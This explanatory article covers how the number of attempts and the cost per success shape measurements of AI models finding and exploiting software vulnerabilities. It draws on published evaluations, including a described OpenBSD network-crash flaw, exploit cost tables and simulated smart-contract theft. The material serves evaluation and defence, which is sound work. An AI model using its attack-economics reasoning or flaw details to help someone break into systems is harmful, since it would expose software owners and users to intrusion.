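# Attempt counts in measuring AI vulnerability discovery, for attackers and for defenders

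## How an AI model searches for vulnerabilities and what each side wants from it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can search software for security flaws. Someone gives the model a program and a set of tools, and the model reads the code, experiments with the running program and reports what it finds. One try is rarely enough, because the same model may find a serious flaw in a program on one try and nothing on the next. People who search in earnest run it hundreds or thousands of times. Any measure of how well a model finds flaws therefore depends on how many tries are included and what counts as a success. Attackers and defenders have reason to count differently, and AI companies now publish figures relevant to both.

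### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do something its owner does not permit, such as crash or reveal private data. To do harm with it, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to achieve a goal.

There can be a large gap between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, divides the process into four levels: finding the vulnerability in the code, triggering it with a test input (a "proof of concept"), running unauthorised code on the target, and reaching an attacker's goal such as stealing data. Many real flaws never get past the second level. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview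 found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The flaw crashes the program, but they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

A more serious case from the same work was a subtle, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver acknowledges which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged stretch was within the permitted range but did not check the start. An attacker could place the start about two billion positions away, which made the arithmetic overflow and two conditions that should exclude each other both come out true. The system would then write to an address that does not exist and crash. Anyone who could reach the machine over the network could crash it this way.

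Until Mythos Preview found it, the OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix can exist yet. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a patch, but many machines still run the old version. Yan uses "one-day" to mean much the same thing. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. An attacker can learn from the patch where the flaw was, and unpatched machines are safe only until someone uses that information to build an exploit.

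The distinction also matters for testing, because a model's training data may include a description of an N-day, and the model could then succeed partly by recalling it. A flaw that nobody has described cannot have been in the training data, which is a large part of why Carlini and colleagues moved from benchmarks of old bugs to searches for new ones.

### One run from start to finish

A run, or attempt, is one try by a model at a search or exploit task, from start to stopping point. Carlini and colleagues describe a typical run in enough detail to follow it.

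The model works in a container, a computing environment cut off from the internet and other systems, which holds the program and its source code. It gets a short prompt that amounts to an instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code and identifies a possible flaw, such as code that accepts more data than it has room for. It then tests for the flaw on the running program, with a debugger if that helps, and goes back to reading if the test doesn't confirm it. This cycle may repeat many times. At the end, the model outputs either a statement that there is no bug or a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem.

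A model's report of a vulnerability is called a finding, whether or not the claim is true. A finding that turns out not to be a real vulnerability is a false positive.

The researchers also coordinate the runs. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Each run then concentrates on a different file, starting with the most promising, because otherwise hundreds of runs might report the same bug. Afterwards the model looks at each report afresh and judges whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that are technically valid but trivial. A thousand runs over a codebase are therefore usually not repeats of one experiment, which matters when interpreting their success rate.

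For some kinds of flaw, a checker can automatically test whether a finding or exploit is real. AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers build into a program, forces a crash whenever the program accesses memory it should not. When Carlini and colleagues used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for memory errors in Firefox, they reported 112 bugs to the browser's developers, and all were real. To check exploits, evaluators often hide a secret string where only a successful break-in can reach it, and they count the run as a success if the model returns the string.

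Logic errors are harder to confirm automatically. If a login page admits a user without a password, the program has done something its designers did not intend, but it has not crashed or accessed forbidden memory. No automatic tool reliably detects such errors, so a person has to read the report and decide whether the flaw is real.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At ordinary settings, two runs from the same prompt soon produce different text.

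Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, does not remove the difference in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Differences inside a model are usually far smaller than this, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks.

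After that the runs diverge, because the model chooses each later token based on all the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of ordinary software repairs and looked for the point where pairs of runs diverged. In one pair, at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other planned to "check" the source. The run that planned to "search for" the code looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. For one of the models, the median point of divergence was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

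Over the full benchmark of 500 tasks, these accidents partly cancel out, but the overall success rate of a single configuration still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repeats. With only one task, there are no other results to average over, and the outcome can change from failure to success between repeats.

Attack runs vary too. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models made 400 runs against one unchanging target. Gemini Flash-Lite achieved full success in 85% of its runs. A small open model, qwen2.5-coder:14b, declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, typically after exploiting one or two of the target's services. Overloaded Anthropic servers cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet's 100 runs, so a failed run is not always evidence about the model. These models are modest by late 2026 standards, so their success rates are a poor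 guide to what current models can do.

Nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, and they point out that one can identify the run that found the 27-year-old flaw only in hindsight.

### What the attacker wants and what the defender wants

An attacker wants one usable way into a program. They discard the failed runs and, once they have a way in, have little interest in the program's other flaws.

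The defender, who may be the software's maker or an organisation that depends on it, wants fewer usable bugs in the software people run. For a finding to help, someone must first triage it, which means reproducing it, removing duplicates and judging its severity. A developer then has to fix the bug without breaking the program, and users have to install the update. Until they do, the bug is an N-day on their machines.

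These later steps are slow. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and partner organisations use Mythos Preview to search important software, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the results. Five months after the project began, the security vendor VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found that 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers and only 202, or 0.8%, had a fix. Some of the delay is deliberate. Carlini and colleagues had professional triagers validate reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with unchecked claims, but the bugs remain in the product while the reports wait.

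Skill at attacking also does not guarantee skill at repair. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three AI systems the same 209 publicly known memory flaws and asked for an attack in one task and a repair in another. An attack passed if it reproduced the observable signs of the exploit, and a repair passed if the patched program built and those signs disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 161 attacks and 175 repairs, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

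Even a repair that passes testing may block one exploit without removing the vulnerability. In a separate experiment on five programs whose flaws had no public solutions, Heldt and colleagues kept testing after the defending model had stopped the original exploit. Another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals. Some of those intervals included unfinished repairs, so this is not a failure rate for finished patches.

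### The claim that attackers need only one success

People in computer security have long held that attackers have the easier job because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists this as one of nine arguments that offence has the advantage, alongside nine that defence does. Lohn writes that attackers can repeat campaigns until they succeed, and that for many goals they "only need a single campaign to be successful". They usually lose little when a campaign fails. If AI lets attackers launch more attacks in the same time, defenders must stop a larger share of them to keep the number of break-ins from rising.

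Lohn attaches several conditions to this. An attacker succeeds only if the whole campaign gets past every defence in its path, so one exploit may not be enough. Failed attempts do the attacker little harm only while they do not alert the defenders and give away the attacker's techniques or infrastructure. Delay can also help the defender, who may only need to hold out until a crisis is over or some piece of data is final. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again after each expulsion.

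A defender with better AI may still be vulnerable to an attacker with weaker AI, depending on how much their findings overlap. Lohn imagines a defending system that identifies and deals with one million likely weaknesses and techniques, and a weaker attacking system that identifies only a thousand. If each draws at random from a common pool, the attacker needs just one item in its thousand that is missing from the defender's million. But if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds and more, none of the attacker's thousand will work. The one-success claim is therefore persuasive only in the first case, and deciding which case applies takes evidence about which bugs different searchers find.

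A run that produces an exploit is a success for the person measuring the model, but an attacker may still have more to do before a campaign succeeds.

### Two kinds of claim from the same runs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help to an attacker, and developers use it to decide on safeguards or release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the large AI companies in this industry body approach these evaluations. Their thresholds mostly concern two risks: that a model could enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it could carry out an entire attack without human help. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Developers often run these tests before they add any safeguards, to learn the most that the model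 can do. Meta's threshold concerns models that find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them.

A defensive-value claim is a claim that a model makes software safer by finding or fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic makes a prominent one in *Project Glasswing* (2026), reporting that it and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Anthropic adds that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what the model finds. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published the same day in May, reports that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits, and to link them into complete attacks, was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding it from general release.

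Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand runs on some program yield a hundred findings, of which sixty are real, and that one of the sixty leads to a working exploit. Someone judging the danger will ask how many attempts it took to get that exploit. Someone judging the defensive value will ask how many of the sixty now have a fix on users' machines, and how many hours people spent on the forty false positives. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to weigh benefits to defenders when they manage these risks, so the same people may well have to consider both. Should they quote the same number for danger and for defensive value when both assessments rest on the same thousand runs?

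## How repeated runs raise the chance of success

Any figure for danger or for defensive value depends on how often a single run succeeds and on how many runs there are. Take one task, such as exploiting a particular flaw in a particular program, and let p be the chance that one run succeeds. This is the task's pass@1. If the runs do not affect each other, the chance that two runs both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that k runs all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one run succeeds, so

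pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p, the chance that a single run succeeds, is 10%, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 runs have a 90% chance. When p is 0.1%, a thousand runs have a 63% chance. For small p, it takes about 1/p runs to reach a 63% chance and about 3/p runs to reach 95%. Someone who can pay for enough runs can therefore be close to certain of at least one success, even with a model that fails on nearly every run.

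### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

An evaluator does not know p and has to estimate pass@k from the number of successes, c, in n runs. The obvious method, putting c/n into the formula in place of p, gives too low an answer on average. Suppose p is 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator makes two runs. There is a 25% chance that both fail, which gives an estimate of 0%, and a 25% chance that both succeed, which gives 100%. The other half of the time, one run succeeds, so c/n is 50% and the estimate is 75%. The average estimate is therefore 62.5%, well below the true value.

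The standard remedy comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested an early OpenAI model on writing short Python functions, with 200 runs per task, and used automatic tests of each function's output as the checker. Their estimator treats the n runs as a pool and works out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains a success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these sets, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so

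estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Five runs with one success form ten possible pairs, six of which contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 40%. The obvious method gives 36%. In the earlier example with two runs, the estimator gives 100% if either run succeeds and 0% otherwise, which averages to exactly 75%.

The estimator only works when k is no larger than n. Measuring pass@1000 directly takes at least a thousand runs on every task.

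### Why average pass@1 is not enough

Suppose a model solves each of a benchmark's ten tasks in 10% of its runs. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and with ten runs per task it will solve six or seven tasks on average. A second model that solves one task every time and the other nine never has the same average pass@1, but it will solve only one task no matter how many runs it gets.

Since both models have the same average, no formula can recover pass@k from the average alone. Putting the average into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives the right answer only when all tasks are equally hard for the model. Otherwise the answer is too high, because many of the extra runs go to tasks that the model already solves reliably or can hardly solve at all. An evaluator has to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

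A result from Anthropic has the same ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. On ten targets, the model gained complete control over what the program executed. If the model can break those ten every time and none of the others, a second round would add nothing. If it instead has about a 1-in-700 chance on each entry point, a second round would break about ten more. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and finding out where would take repeated runs on the same targets.

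### When every run has to succeed

pass@k gives full credit for one success, however many failures surround it. Someone who wants to run a model once on each new version of a program will care more about whether it succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks, introduced a measure of this kind of reliability: the chance that all k runs succeed. The paper's symbol for it, pass^k, is easy to confuse with pass@k, so "all-k success" is a clearer name.

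If runs on a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed (all-k success) is pᵏ. A model that succeeds in 90% of its runs will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Given c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimator of all-k success is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of all-2 success is 60%. The estimate of pass@2 from the same runs is 100%, because no pair contains two failures.

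When tasks vary in difficulty, pass@k is lower than the average pass@1 would suggest, and all-k success is higher. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex coding agent with GPT-5 twice on 104 web-hacking tasks. It solved 70 tasks in each run. If its chance of success had been 67% on every task, we would expect it to solve about 93 tasks at least once and 47 both times. It actually solved 81 at least once and 59 both times.

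The same thing happens with much stronger models. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave eleven agents four runs at each of 250 defensive tasks. In each task the agent received a real open-source program with planted vulnerabilities and had to find and repair them, without any hint of what or where they were. The results for three of the agents, with all-4 success worked out from the task counts, were:

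| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | All-4 success | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% | 92 |

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5.5, four runs per task would have solved 98.8% of the tasks at least once, instead of 79.2%. The agents' ranking also depends on whether they are compared on pass@1 or pass@4. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable of the eleven agents, but retries helped it little because there were few tasks that it solved in some runs and failed in others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.6 points lower than GPT-6 Astra on pass@1 but higher on pass@4.

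### How the share of solved tasks grows

In the 2021 experiment, OpenAI's model solved 28.8% of 164 programming tasks with one run and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues show three of the tasks, which the model had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in one run. By the formula, in ten runs it would almost certainly solve the easiest, and would have an 84% chance of solving the middle one and a 5% chance of solving the hardest. Even in a hundred runs, it would probably not solve the hardest. As runs accumulate, the unsolved tasks are increasingly those where another run helps least.

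Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended such experiments to as many as 10,000 runs per task. On a benchmark of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one run and 56% with 250, when the best single-run result for any system was 43%. On programming-contest problems, a small Google model rose from 0.02% with one run to 7.1% with 10,000. Often each tenfold increase in runs added a similar number of percentage points. But the older Pythia models solved none of the contest problems, even with 10,000 runs per problem.

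The share of tasks solved grows slowly, even though the chance of continued failure on any single task shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by the spread of difficulty, since nearly impossible tasks usually remain unsolved even after many runs. If a large set of tasks has values of p spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is 1/(k + 1), so nine runs leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and 99 runs leave 1%. On a single task with p at 50%, the average for this set, nine runs would all fail only 0.2% of the time.

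Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. For large k, the success rate grows as a power law (roughly, each tenfold increase in runs divides the unsolved share by a constant) when the number of tasks with p close to zero follows a matching pattern, and under mild conditions only then. They tested this on mathematics problems and on attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. For one chatbot, a small Llama 3 model, the success rate grew faster than any power law. That chatbot eventually complied with every request, so there were no nearly impossible cases to slow the growth.

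The results of many runs are hard to predict from a few, because the outcome depends mostly on tasks where the evaluator has seen few successes or none. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common method of fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results for small numbers of runs, because the line may describe only the early part of the curve. They instead estimate how difficulty is distributed across the tasks and propose using more of the runs on the hardest ones. When checked against 10,000 actual runs per task, their predictions were consistently more accurate than those of earlier methods.

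In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried up to ten runs per task on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to break into something to retrieve a hidden string. Extra runs significantly raised the success rate here too, with diminishing returns. Their model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, is far behind current ones, so the way its success rate changed with more runs is more informative than the rate itself.

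### What zero successes permit one to say

If all n runs fail, the estimator gives a pass@k of zero for every k up to n. That looks more conclusive than it is. A better approach is to ask how large p could be before n straight failures would be surprising. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were any larger, there would have been a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A hundred failures therefore allow an evaluator to say, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3%. A thousand failures bring the bound down to 0.3%. The approximation is poor for very small n. After five failures the exact bound is 45%.

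An attacker who makes more runs than the evaluator may succeed even if the evaluator saw no successes. If each run has a 0.3% chance of success, an evaluator who makes a hundred runs has a 74% chance of seeing them all fail. An attacker who makes a thousand runs on the same task has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A strict standard for success can also hide tasks that a model solves only occasionally. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is mostly by researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. The paper used five runs per task and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs succeeded. This keeps lucky successes out of a comparison between models. But a task that a model solves in one run out of ten would meet the standard only 8% of the time,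 even though someone with a hundred runs would almost certainly solve it at least once.

The 3/n bound also applies only to repeated runs on the same task. Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD mostly targeted different files, so a file in which the model found nothing may have had very few runs.

### When runs fail together

The formula for pass@k assumes that runs are independent and have the same p, but runs of one model have a lot in common, including gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a model knows the technique needed for half of a set of tasks. It solves each of those tasks in 20% of its runs and never solves the rest. For a task picked at random, the chance that the first run succeeds is 10%. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 45%, compared with 65% if the runs were independent, and no number of runs can raise the chance above 50%. Each failure makes it more likely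 that the task is one the model cannot do, and that the remaining runs will also fail.

Runs can fail together for other reasons, such as the overloaded servers mentioned earlier. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a run as a failure if the company's safety filter blocks the request, and a filter that blocks one run may well block the other three. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests AI agents under conditions similar to everyday use, notes that pᵏ is correct for independent runs but real runs often deviate from it because they are linked.

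Successful runs can resemble each other too. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested how well five agents could find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, with two runs for each combination of app, agent and attack conditions. At least one run produced a working exploit in 77 combinations, and both did in 47. When both succeeded, they almost always exploited the same vulnerability, so the second success usually added nothing for someone trying to find as many different vulnerabilities as possible. A second run would have helped an attacker in the 30 cases where only one run worked.

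*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on evaluating hacking agents in realistic settings, proposes merging the findings from all runs, removing duplicates and tracking how the total grows. An agent that does only moderately well in each run can still be very useful if its runs turn up different vulnerabilities.

A searcher can make runs less alike by using several models, as well as by aiming runs at different files. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, and the three leading agents together solved 226. Some of that gain comes from making twelve runs per task instead of four, but the models also solved different tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 that GPT-6 Astra never did.

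The setup with the best pass@1 may be the wrong one for many runs. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single run and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, which helps when only one has to be right. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, on 300 question-answering tasks with 128 runs each. The harness with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128. When Wei and colleagues trained their hacking agent on its own successful runs, longer training raised its pass@1 on the tasks it had practised on, but its answers became less varied and its pass@k for larger k fell.

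Dependence between runs can also help the attacker. Wei and colleagues let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed run, based on what had gone wrong, and it solved more tasks than in the same number of independent runs. Because p changes from one run to the next, the usual estimator no longer applies, and they counted the solved tasks directly. Kazdan and colleagues' predictions likewise exclude methods that learn from earlier tries. A pass@k based on independent runs can therefore underestimate an attacker who learns from failures.

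### The budget of each run

A pass@10 figure means little unless readers know the limit on each of the ten runs, which evaluators can set in tokens, time, steps or money. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed one hour per run, and Dhakal and colleagues stopped GPT-5 at $0.75 per task. A run that reaches its limit counts as a failure unless it has already done enough to pass, even if the model was making progress.

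AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests run with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the limit per run rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

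Fifty million tokens would also cover 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. Whether that is better depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks. If the model has a 5% chance on every task in each short run, 25 short runs will solve 72% of the tasks and easily beat the single long run. If it always solves the same one task in twenty and never the others, 25 short runs will still solve only 5%, and the long run is far better. The average is again not enough to tell these cases apart, so an evaluator needs results for individual tasks.

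Some tasks are too long for short runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* discusses The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A hundred separate runs of 10 million tokens would presumably all fail, and the 3/n bound from those failures would apply only to runs of that length. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that progress rose with the amount of computation without levelling off.

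McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into several shorter runs worked best on question-answering tasks and worst on tasks where the model acts in an environment that keeps its state, such as a computer it is modifying. Searching for vulnerabilities is closer to the second kind. On the study's 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores at that limit are lower bounds on what they can do.

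Even a single run can include repeated attempts. In their main experiment, which included software, mathematics and medical tasks, McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. Resubmitting raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A pass@1 score from such a test is not comparable with one from a test that accepts only the first answer.

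### Recognising a success

One success in a thousand runs is useful only to someone who can identify the successful run. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model gets when an oracle that already knows the tests picks its best answer. In a hundred runs per task, a specially trained version of their model produced at least one correct function for 77.5% of the tasks. When they picked the answer the model was most confident in, only 44.5% of the picks were correct.

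Making more runs does not close this gap. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama 3 model competition mathematics problems, with no automatic way to check its reasoning. At least one correct answer appeared for 82.9% of the problems with a hundred runs, and for 98.4% with 10,000. To select an answer, they tried taking the most common one, the one a scoring model rated highest, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the best improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. The methods could not pick out the correct answers as these became rarer among the wrong ones.

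With a perfect checker, the gap disappears and pass@k measures usable skill. Even rare checker mistakes can distort the measurement, because they accumulate as k grows. If a checker wrongly accepts one failed run in a thousand, a model that can never solve the task has a 63% chance of appearing to have solved it after a thousand runs. Checkers in real benchmarks do make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in their software benchmark had tests that could give different results for the same answer. For 35 of the 122 programming-contest problems they examined, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

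The checker comes closest to perfect for memory errors. A program that writes outside the memory set aside for it is doing something wrong whatever its purpose, so the same crash detector works for a browser, a video library or an operating system. All 112 Firefox findings that Carlini and colleagues reported were real, which is good evidence of the detector's accuracy. By the 3/n bound, having no false positives in 112 findings puts the false positive rate for findings of this kind below about 3%, with 95% confidence. They had also found no false positives in several hundred runs over FFmpeg with the same detector.

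These figures cover only findings that had already passed a crash test, so they do not measure the precision of all the model's claims or how many memory errors it missed.

Flaws in a program's logic have no equivalent test, because whether something is a flaw depends on what the program is supposed to do. A file server that lets a visitor read files outside the shared folder has a serious vulnerability, but a backup program is supposed to read those same files. An automatic checker would need a precise description of who may do what to tell the two cases apart, and most software has no such description.

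Benchmark creators can avoid this problem because they know which flaws they planted. For each task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote exploits for the planted flaws and tests of the program's normal functions, then refined these checks by hand and with panels of AI judges. They note that several other defensive benchmarks rely on crash detectors for memory errors, so they cover only one to four of the ten categories in a widely used list of web security risks. Someone searching real software for unknown flaws has no such tests.

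Wei and colleagues argue that hacking tasks inherently have perfect checkers, since an attacker who gets into a system or retrieves secret data can see that the attack worked. That is true of a completed attack on a real target, but less true of an automated tool that has to decide whether it has found a flaw. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) point out in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* that the operating system observes a crash directly, whereas many checks for web vulnerabilities rely on text from the system being tested, which can be misleading.

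Without a good checker, extra runs produce more false positives along with more real findings. Suppose a program has one logic flaw, and each run has a 1% chance of finding it and a 20% chance of reporting a flaw that does not exist. A hundred runs have a 63% chance of finding the real flaw and produce about 20 false positives. Three hundred runs raise the chance to 95% but produce about 60 false positives, and a person has to read every report to find out which are real.

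## Measuring for an attacker by the cost of one working exploit

An attacker with a reliable checker has little need to read through false positives, and often only the cost of the runs limits the number of tries. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 1% of its runs, at $1 a run. Even at that low success rate, a break-in costs only $100 on average.

Irregular, a company that evaluates models for their developers, argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* (2025) that repeated failure on a test usually means a person lacks the skill, but a model may have the skill and show it only occasionally. The main barrier is then the price of enough runs. The argument mainly concerns groups with modest resources that can try many systems, lose little when an attempt fails and need only an occasional success. Such groups could afford an attack that costs $100 or even $1,000. The argument is weaker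 for a state agency pursuing one well-guarded system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

According to heise online's *AI and Security*, the security researcher Sean Heelan similarly expects a group's ability to develop exploits to depend less on how many hackers it employs than on how many tokens it can process in a given time, which is mainly a matter of money.

### Expected cost per success

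Irregular proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, failures included, divided by the number of successes. One can also work it out from p, the chance that a run succeeds, and c, the average cost of a run. Suppose an attacker repeats independent runs until one succeeds, and let N be the average number of runs this takes. The attacker always makes the first run. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with another N runs to expect. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Each run costs c on average, and therefore

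expected cost per success = c / p

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) had used the same formula eight months earlier to compare language models on arithmetic, general knowledge and competition mathematics. Like the formula for pass@k, it assumes that runs are independent and have the same p. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who adapts after each failure and so may pay less. *COGNITION* (2025), a paper on using models to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), states this restriction explicitly.

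Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model of the time:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular thinks evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, since many attackers could afford these sums. That seems reasonable for the attackers it has in mind, but the dollar figures are less certain than they look. One success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% rate. That result alone would give a 95% confidence interval for p of 0.1% to 21%, which puts the expected cost between about $190 and $38,000.

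### Why failed runs count

In both of Irregular's examples, a successful run costs less than an average one because the model stops when it reaches the goal, whereas many failed runs continue until they hit the limit. But an attacker also has to pay for the failures, about 58 for each success on the cryptographic challenge. Quoting the successful run's $2.87 as the price of that attack, instead of $224, would understate it by a factor of 78. On the network challenge, the same mistake would understate the price by a factor of 135.

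AISI reports that a model searching a shared computing system found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. That model used less than £150 worth of tokens, while the whole project, which compared several models, used just under £1,000. There is a similar gap in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, where the run that found the 27-year-old flaw was one of about a thousand.

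An attacker's failed attempts can also be spread over many targets. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In a simulation, they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The search cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per run, and produced two working exploits, at $1,738 each. The average exploit would have earned $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per exploit.

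Two exploits are too few to show that such a search would reliably make a profit. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, either because they had no profitable flaw or because the agent wasn't capable of finding it. An attacker who could screen out such contracts beforehand would pay less per exploit, even with the same model. Spending another $1,738 on the same contracts might not produce a third exploit, because there may be none left that GPT-5 can find.

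### The chance of success within a budget

The expected cost is an average over good and bad luck. At a 1% success rate and $1 a run, an attacker with $100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. An even chance takes $69, and a 95% chance takes about $299. In general, a budget of B pays for about B/c runs, so

chance of success within budget B = 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, a 95% chance of at least one success costs about three times the expected cost per success. For Irregular's two challenges, that would be about $670 and $2,850.

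A gang that attacks hundreds of similar systems can plan with the average cost per working exploit, because its luck will roughly even out. Someone who wants to break into one particular system needs to know their chance of succeeding within their budget.

It also matters whether the cost refers to one task or to a whole set. The previous section compared a model that solves each of ten tasks in 10% of its runs with one that always solves one task and never the other nine. If a run costs $1, both models average $10 per success over the whole set. For the first model, $10 is also the expected cost of solving any particular task. The second solves one task for $1 and can't solve the others at any price. Erol and colleagues avoid this confusion by calculating the cost separately for each problem.

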